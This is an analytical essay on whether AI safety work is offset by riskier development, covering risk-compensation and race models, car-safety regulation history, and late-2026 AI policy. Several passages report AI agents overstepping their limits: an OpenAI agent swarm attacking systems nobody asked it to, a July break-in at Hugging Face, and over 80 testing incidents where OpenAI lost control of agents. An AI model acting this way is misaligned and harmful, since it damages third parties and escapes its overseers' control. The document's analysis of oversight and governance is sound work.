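With a ceiling on capability, safety work does harm at first, because it leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Once the developer reaches the ceiling, it can't convert further safety work into capability, so all of that work lowers risk. Trammell thinks aviation followed this course. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, since airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

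The ceiling can be a legal limit or the point where more capability isn't worth its cost. A limit also improves survival without extra safety work. With S still at 2, holding C to 0.5 gives the same survival of 0.78 as S = 4 with a ceiling of 1, but it allows only half the capability. Here, the limit keeps the developer from offsetting the safety gain with more capability, while engineering lets people have more of the technology at a given risk.

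A developer that overestimates its safety work can make things worse. If it thinks the work is twice as effective as it is, it chooses C = 2S - k. At S = 4, C is 7 and the survival probability is 0.17.

### The reply that developers are not holding back

Trammell doesn't claim that AI developers behave this way. He expects the offset to be partial in most fields, and notes that risk stays lower until developers respond. The main objection to applying the model to AI is that it assumes developers are holding back a lot because of safety. A company that already releases the most capable system it can build, as soon as it can, has no restraint to give up, so nothing offsets the benefit of its safety work.

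Trammell accepted this, and guessed that safety concerns were not yet restraining developers much. He expected those concerns to restrain them more if companies became able to build systems with enormous potential benefits but large risks.

Another reply is that much safety research, such as tests of dangerous abilities, also helps companies agree on how large the risk is. If every developer is holding back, the danger comes mainly from whichever one is least worried, and shared evidence makes it less likely that one will be far less worried than the rest. This seems right for research that reveals risk, but a better safeguard classifier mostly reduces risk, and could still encourage a developer to take more risk with a release.

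### Did holding back begin in late 2026?

The objection was easier to make before companies began announcing delays. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should slow down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

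Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

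The company also committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in its own research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

These steps require some sacrifice from Anthropic, but they may not slow AI much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate is that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

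| Wait before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even the longer wait gains about four months of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

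Amodei answers that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because six weeks may be a real commercial sacrifice and still make little difference to when dangerous systems arrive. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is restraint. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway.

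So developers have probably begun to hold back, but only a little. This limits how much they can compensate for safer systems, because they can only give up restraint they already exercise. By these estimates, dangerous capabilities would arrive some weeks sooner if Anthropic dropped both measures. Companies may also hold back in ways they haven't announced, so the true limit could be higher.

Better safety engineering would affect the two measures differently. Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, so faster progress on either could shorten such a delay. In Trammell's formula, a developer that always waits for the same probability of survival raises C exactly in step with S, and f is -1. Such a standard is still worth having because it stops risk from rising, but new safety research then only speeds up development unless the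 developer also tightens the standard. The 14-day wait has a fixed length, so safety research cannot shorten it, although managers can end the experiment.

### Adding rivals

Trammell models a developer with no competitors. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Such pressure could strengthen risk compensation, which economists have found to be especially strong among drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where going slightly faster can win the race.

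The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes competing AI companies in a similar way. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version, explains it with a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so the system a company was already planning becomes safer. But each company then chooses a new point on the curve and, because it wants to beat its rivals, moves towards performance, which can cancel the entire safety benefit.

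As in Trammell's model, companies stop responding to safer systems by taking more risk once they reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed. Safety work may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at that limit. If companies are moderately careful, a small safety improvement may make them more reckless, and only a very large one is sure to help.

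The two models differ on how often safety work makes things worse overall. Trammell expects this outcome whenever a developer is far below its ceiling and prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. Modeling Cooperation calls it "highly unlikely" in practice, partly because the safety improvement would have to work at every level of performance. In Trammell's formula it does, because doubling S offsets a doubling of C however large C already is. Real safeguards may not scale like that. A classifier that catches a coding agent's mistakes might do little to control a far more capable system, so it would give a developer less reason to release one. Trammell recommends work that makes modest systems much safer without doing the same for the most dangerous ones.

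Giving the more careful company an advantage doesn't always help either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their computing power between safety and performance. A subsidy so large that rivals practically can't compete makes the outcome very safe, because the favoured company no longer has to worry about losing. But subsidising a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often lowers safety.

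### When a rule lets someone else cut back

A developer can also cut its own safety spending because another company has to make up the difference. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a company that makes a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Safer products bring in more money, which the two share. If a regulator sets a weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone, the general-purpose developer can cut its safety spending so much that the final product is less safe than it would be with no rule.

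A small example using the simplest version of their equations shows how. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns 2, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 0.5 units costs 0.25. The numbers are invented, and the equal split is a simplification because the companies in the paper can bargain over it.

| Minimum safety required | Added by general developer | Added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
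|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8, specialist only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.5 whatever the developer does, so any safety the developer adds raises their income. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the product up to 0.8, the developer can add nothing and rely on the specialist to reach that minimum. The developer then earns more and the specialist much less. Suitable minimums for both companies make the product safer and leave both better off than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

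A strict enough rule on the specialist alone would not lower safety, because the product would have to meet the minimum. Laufer and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that regulation usually backfires, but it suggests that an analyst who adds a safeguard at the end of the chain should ask what the company at the start will stop doing.

### What people did in a race experiment

Mathematical models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by analysing the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round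 had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything from the game. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different pairs. A player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

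The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The rules help explain why the maximum risk made no significant difference. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each ends with 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even in the 90 per cent version, and that player's expected payoff rises to about 99 units.

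The rival's last choice mattered more. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risk. But this result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. It also didn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions failed, and they say the patterns do not establish cause. Every participant was in a race, so the study cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

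The finding about rivals' moves still suggests that one AI company's visible corner-cutting may spread, even among people who don't especially like risk. Participants in the experiment bore the risk themselves, however. In a real AI race, much of the harm would fall on other people, so a company would have even less reason to hold back.

### A race with shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes that shared harm in a model of three AI labs. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Arriving earlier also improves a lab's chance of winning the market.

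Gan measures how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept the delay. If one rule set the pace for everyone, 0.25 percentage points would be enough. A lab racing its competitors requires 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Competition for the market accounts for 7.5 points of the gap, and ignoring the danger to other labs accounts for only 0.5.

The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule it takes 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance.

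This makes it possible to estimate f for developers. When safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs did not change their behaviour. But they raise the share of their computing power that goes into capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the cases Gan tried, racing labs offset 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain, which puts f between about -0.26 and -0.34. In the case with the most productive safety research, the labs reached the highest research share the model allows, and the offset was smaller than in the previous case.

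These values are much milder than Trammell's, but neither model is based on measurements of real companies. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that the labs would put half their computing power into capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. Racing still reduces safety a great deal in that case, but the contest for the market accounts for less of the reduction.

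One lab slowing down on its own reduces risk far less than a common rule would. If it adopts the rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Part of it comes from the rivals slowing down too, so Anthropic's delays might do more than their direct effect on its own schedule suggests. But the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and in some versions of the model a small slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up.

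### Slowing down together

Many industry leaders say they would prefer to slow down together. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

Agreeing on a pace of development is legally risky because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American guidance allows regulators to weigh the benefits of joint research and common standards against their harm to competition. Gan argues for distinguishing agreements about safety or the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but says the model does not prove that an antitrust exemption would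 be harmless. That caution is reasonable because a pact that slows every leading company also protects each one from being overtaken.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings on safety standards, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects it to lower risk without slowing the race. Even if it led every lab to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also set the pace.

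Gan's other way of slowing the race is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately, which requires no agreement on speed. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs would withhold some findings. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### Testing a particular fix

An analyst can judge whether a developer is likely to use up a safety gain by asking three questions:

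1. Is safety what now limits this developer?
2. Does the fix make a riskier system cheaper to release?
3. Does anything cap what the developer can release?

The best evidence on the first is a decision the developer has already linked to safety, such as delaying a training run or switching off a feature. General statements of concern are weaker evidence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and replies that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't.

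| Fix | Is safety the limit? | Does it make a riskier step cheaper? | Is there a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security for model weights | Yes, Anthropic delayed pretraining partly for this | Yes, the next training run can start | Only the 14-day wait, which limits how Anthropic uses the finished model |
| Better monitoring of test runs | Yes, Anthropic has cut live internet access until it confirms its monitoring | Yes, live access can return | None announced |
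| A confirmed phone number on a police tip site | No | No | Not needed |

If safety isn't limiting the developer, or the fix doesn't help it do anything riskier, f is probably close to 0. If safety is limiting the developer, the fix makes a riskier step easier and nothing caps release, it seems sensible to try both -0.3, from Gan's model, and -1, which describes a developer that keeps risk fixed. A value below -1 is possible if the fix works equally well on much more dangerous systems. With an effective cap, f should move towards 0 once the developer reaches it.

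An analyst can also write down what the developer would do with and without the fix, and compare the total expected harm. Suppose new monitoring halves the expected harm from each test on the live internet. If Anthropic would run 1,000 such tests either way, the monitoring halves the total expected harm. If it would run none without the monitoring and 1,000 with it, the monitoring increases the total expected harm, and the analyst has to ask whether what the company learns from those tests justifies the added harm.

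## Working out who must install a fix, and whether they will

A protection can work by itself, and keep working after people respond to it, but it does nothing if nobody installs it. The last question in the procedure is whether the people who would have to install a fix have a reason to. In car safety, for example, American regulators first proposed automatic crash protection in 1969, but airbags did not become compulsory in every new car until almost thirty years later.

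### How airbags became compulsory

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966, and Haddon became the first head of the agency it created, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 legal history, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Congress wanted the agency to write rules that made carmakers develop safety technology they would not otherwise have pursued, with cost as a secondary concern. Congress added the power to order recalls of defective cars almost as an afterthought.

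The agency's first standards mostly covered equipment that carmakers already knew how to make. Its rule on automatic restraints, such as airbags and belts that close around the passenger, required much more of them. The companies sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule because the agency's crash test was not objective enough.

The ruling left one option, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and many complained to Congress. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year, but Congress banned the agency from requiring them or any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

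The interlock forced drivers to take an active measure on every trip, so people who cite this episode as a defeat for passive protection are mistaken. The agency had said in 1971 that the device was not passive, and had opposed it. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed it. Ford executives met President Nixon, and the interlock went into the proposed rule.

The fight over airbags continued with a 1977 rule that required automatic restraints. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. In 1984 the government decided that carmakers would have to install automatic restraints unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. Many states did, but not enough to release the carmakers. Congress required airbags in a 1991 law, which covered all new cars by the 1998 model year.

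In 2004 NHTSA estimated that car-safety technology saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. For 2002 alone it credited belts with 14,570 lives and airbags with 2,473. Many older cars still had no airbags, but the comparison suggests that passive devices do not always save more lives than devices people must choose to use. The agency found that the largest gains came with the belt laws, which the fight over automatic restraints had helped bring about.

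The totals probably overstate what federal rules achieved. NHTSA compared actual deaths with an estimate of how many would have occurred if cars had kept their 1960 equipment and nobody had worn a belt. But carmakers had introduced all 18 of the passenger-car technologies it counted before a standard required them, and 14 were in at least half of new cars when their standards took effect. The death rate was also falling for other reasons. Occupant deaths per 100 million miles fell from 4.57 in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002, and the agency estimated that the 2002 rate would have been 2.18 without the technologies. By those figures, nearly three-quarters of the fall would have happened anyway, although the technologies cut the 2002 rate by more than two-fifths.

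After its early defeats the agency gradually turned from writing standards to ordering recalls. Courts had made recalls easy. The government had only to show that a safety part had failed more than a trivial number of times, and did not need to show that anyone had crashed. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. But in a later federal survey the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4 per cent of crashes, so recalls could not do much about the rest. (One econometric study did find that recalling a model cut that model's accidents by about a tenth.)

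The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes this history. He told Congress in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing rules and that the court cases had not caused a rise in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the later rules did little. Seven standards dating from the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5 per cent of the lives that NHTSA credited its rules with saving in 2002. When the agency returned to rule-making around 2000, it largely required equipment that carmakers were already installing.

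### Who is in a position to act

In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* turned attention from reckless drivers to the companies that built their cars. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adapts his title to AI. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells one kind of case from another. The paper argues that developers mistake good scores for safety, which depends on the whole system in use, including the people who rely on a model and the organisation that deploys it.

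American hospitals used a model to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its developers used patients' past medical costs as a measure of illness. Black patients had spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model could predict costs perfectly and still make this mistake, so testing its cost predictions would not reveal it.

Kroll and colleagues list six conditions that preceded disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger: organisations misjudged risks, rewarded the wrong things, rushed, suppressed bad news, assumed that safe parts make a safe whole, and pushed responsibility down to operators. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose attention had lapsed, as often happens when a machine usually works. The researcher Madeleine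 Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure of the larger system.

The paper also criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random. A rushed schedule, for instance, can open holes in every layer at once.

The evidence supports the claim that a safe model is not enough, but it does not show that changes to the model matter little. Kroll and colleagues say they do not dismiss technical work, but they reject asking which risks come "from AI" itself, as opposed to the settings where people use it. That seems too restrictive for agents that can attack a stranger's computers without being asked to. Both the model's behaviour and poor isolation and monitoring contribute to such an attack.

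A study of recorded incidents gives a better idea of how often the model is the right place to intervene. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six routes to harm. Hoffmann derived them from over 200 of the more than 1,200 cases then in the AI Incident Database and checked the list against a random sample of 200. The last column below is an inference from the study about who could install a remedy.

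| Route to harm | What happens | Who can install a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a harmful product, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures | App stores and lawmakers, since the developer won't |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harm | The developer |
| Attack on an AI system | An intruder makes the system misbehave | The developer and the organisation running it |
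| AI failure | The system makes an error or shows bias | The developer |
| Failure of human oversight | The person and the machine together miss a problem | The organisation using the system |
| Integration harm | Using the system in that setting does damage nobody intended | The organisation using the system |

Model developers can do little about the last two by themselves. A hospital decides how many alerts a nurse has to check, and an employer decides whether software should rank job applicants at all.

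Hoffmann also found that harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, and warned against rules that cover only the most powerful models. The database depends on what journalists report, and the study came out before the agent break-ins of 2026, so it provides little evidence of how much damage the strongest models can now do. Its list of routes will stay useful for longer, because new capabilities don't close old routes.

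### Four tests for a fix

Once an analyst knows who would have to install a fix, four tests help to predict whether they will do so and whether it will last:

1. Does the party that must install it bear the harm?
2. Can outsiders see that it is installed?
3. Can it be removed later?
4. Does one hold-out undo it?

A company has good reason to restrict its agents when they could destroy its own database, but less reason when they might damage a stranger's. Customers can give it a reason if they will pay for the protection. The drafters of the 1966 act assumed that safety did not sell cars. Mashaw and Harfst think that it now does, at least in some forms, which helps explain why carmakers install some devices before any rule requires them. But customers pay mainly for their own protection, and the people an AI system harms are often not its customers.

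Being able to see whether a fix is in place matters most when the installer has no motive of its own, because somebody else then has to check. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it. Outsiders can also send test requests to a public chatbot, but they cannot see whether a developer has cut its test agents off from the internet. Software may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues more hopefully that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can verify. The auditors would need access to the company to do so.

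Unusually, the interlock failed the third test because Congress removed it. Users, managers and legislators can all remove a protection, and the more it annoys people, the more likely they are to try. Protections are easiest to remove when a model's weights are openly released. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

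The fourth test depends on whether harm can move from one developer to another. Suppose ten developers each receive ten of 100 harmful requests, and nine of them install a safeguard that stops 80 per cent. The number of harmful requests that succeed falls from 100 to 28 if the blocked users give up. If half of them try the tenth developer, it falls only to 64, and if all of them do, it stays at 100. Accidents don't move in this way. When a safeguard stops an agent from accidentally deleting one company's files, the accident doesn't shift to a company with weaker protection, so safeguards at nine of the ten developers still prevent most of the damage.

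| Fix | Installer bears the harm? | Outsiders can see it? | Removable? | One hold-out undoes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Partly, through lost sales and lawsuits | Yes | With some effort | No |
| Limits on a company's agents, to protect its own data | Yes | Rarely, but they don't need to | Yes | No |
| Isolation of a developer's test agents, to protect other companies | Only through lawsuits and lost reputation | Not without access | Yes, by managers | No |
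| Safeguard classifier against deliberate misuse | Only slightly | Partly, by sending test requests | Yes, by the developer | Often |

Companies don't need a law to make them protect their own data. Isolating test agents is a good candidate for a rule because it works even if a competitor doesn't do it, but the rule will achieve little without inspections. A rule on misuse has to cover nearly every developer whose system is capable enough for that misuse, including developers abroad.

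### What each institutional tool changes

A binding standard takes the decision away from the installer, so it can work even when the installer bears none of the harm. Car safety provides fairly good evidence that standards work, subject to the reservations already given about counting lives. But a standard has to survive court challenges. NHTSA lost six of the ten rule-making cases that went to judgment in its first decade, partly because judges wanted real-world proof that a technology was practical before anyone had installed it. An industry executive reportedly said that carmakers fought even minor rules because tying the agency up in "so many little things" kept it from the big ones.

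Approval before release requires a company to show that its product is acceptable before it can earn money from it. The best-known success came in 1960 and 1961, when the American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The drawbacks are harder to see. Peltzman, the economist who doubted the car-safety rules, argued in 1973 that a stricter drug law had more than halved the number of new medicines without making them noticeably better. The quality of an approval also depends on the information behind it. When Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX, according to Kroll and colleagues, it pointed to the record of a similar subsystem in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and two of the aircraft crashed.

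Liability makes the party that could have prevented a harm pay for it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of damage, of which only $1 million would have fallen on the developer. Without liability, the developer saves money by leaving it out. If victims can recover half of the other $9 million in court, the safeguard saves the developer $5.5 million and is worth installing. If they can recover only a tenth, it saves $1.9 million, slightly less than it costs. People harmed by AI may struggle to find out whose system harmed them or to prove that a safeguard would have helped. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so liability gives weak protection against a catastrophe.

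Lawsuits and market pressure both pushed carmakers to install safety devices, and historians cannot easily separate their effects. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that the combination would have spread some of these devices even without a rule requiring them.

Insurance replaces an uncertain future loss with an annual premium, and an insurer can charge less to customers who take precautions. It also gives the insurer a financial interest in other people's safety. The insurer State Farm brought the case in which the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation of the automatic-restraint rule, and insurers fund the institute where Haddon's colleagues filmed their crashes. Car insurers can use millions of claims to estimate what a precaution is worth, but insurers of frontier AI have few claims to use, and a handful of very large losses would be hard to price. A policy that costs the same whatever the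 developer does would weaken its reason to take precautions, because it would have less to lose from an accident.

Incident reporting lets outsiders see failures that a company would rather not disclose. In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes can often avoid a penalty, and Kroll and colleagues think people need this kind of protection to raise hazards safely. Air travel became much safer while the system was running, but many other things also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

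The case for making AI companies report incidents is easier to document. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. It had publicly disclosed 27. If the allegation is right, voluntary disclosure revealed at most about a third of the incidents.

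Independent investigations can reveal more than a company's own account, which tends to leave out embarrassing details. The American agency that investigates air crashes is separate from the one that regulates airlines, and it looks for causes without deciding who should pay. It can also rely on flight recorders. Software developers could keep more complete records than aircraft do, but Kroll and colleagues find that developers seldom record why they made a decision. No equivalent agency can demand those records after every serious AI incident. OpenAI has published independent reports on its July break-in, which is useful, but an investigator invited by the company depends on it for access.

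A company can also bind itself. Many companies that run large websites give their engineers an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure per period. When a service exceeds it, the engineers can stop new features from launching until the service is reliable again, and a manager who overrules them has to explain why. Kroll and colleagues think this works because executives accept the limit before a launch is at stake. But a company also loses customers when its website goes down, and it would not have that incentive to keep to an error budget for harm to strangers.

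### American, state and European rules in late 2026

The US federal government had more power over frontier AI in practice than on paper. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and expressly stated that it did not create a licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the export laws unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public until 1 July. Later in June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to launch more widely.

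*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that does not cooperate. The argument is persuasive about the large American companies, but the system lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that normally come with a licence. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to another analysis by the same writer, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). An article in the law journal Just Security argued that the June order could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit, since Congress had not authorised one.

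The White House accord that six companies signed in September now has deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Each company must also set up an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Auditors could improve visibility considerably if they publish their findings, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

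Three bills before Congress would replace this arrangement with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
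| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Leave safety standards non-binding |

The SAFE AI Act uses the most tools of the three and was the only one with a sponsor from each party. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. That delay is a serious weakness if AI is likely to change a great deal in that time.

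None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In December 2025 an executive order sought to pre-empt or penalise state regulation that the administration considered burdensome, and the law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any steps to carry it out. A draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have suspended state rules for three years. As late as September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for developers with an override of state laws.

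States matter because their laws already impose duties. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the expanded version of California's SB 53 in July 2025. The bill became law that September and took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law makes safety work more visible but does not require any particular safeguard.

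Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act's timetable allows the European Commission to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell whether these rules prevent harm.

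### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The suit will test whether existing law can hold a developer liable for what its agents do during the developer's own experiments. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

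Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A spokesman for OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if that is true, it may be a poor defence, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. But the reply does point to a limit of lawsuits, since a court order would bind only OpenAI.

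The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. The total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled people. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and give up any profits from them. The order to stop could matter more than the money, because it could work like a safety standard for one company.

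Courts have disagreed in earlier nuisance cases. In California, paint manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after courts held that promoting lead paint for use in homes had created a public nuisance. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected the same theory in 2021 when the state used it against an opioid maker. The OpenAI case also raises a newer question about control, because neither lead paint nor opioids act by themselves.

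Even if the state won, it would be unclear how much liability had changed OpenAI's behaviour. By 26 August, before Bonta announced his investigation, the company had said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Bad publicity, or a general fear of lawsuits, may have been enough to prompt those fixes. The suit could still affect how long OpenAI keeps them, and what other developers do before they have a break-in of their own.

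### The case against early rules

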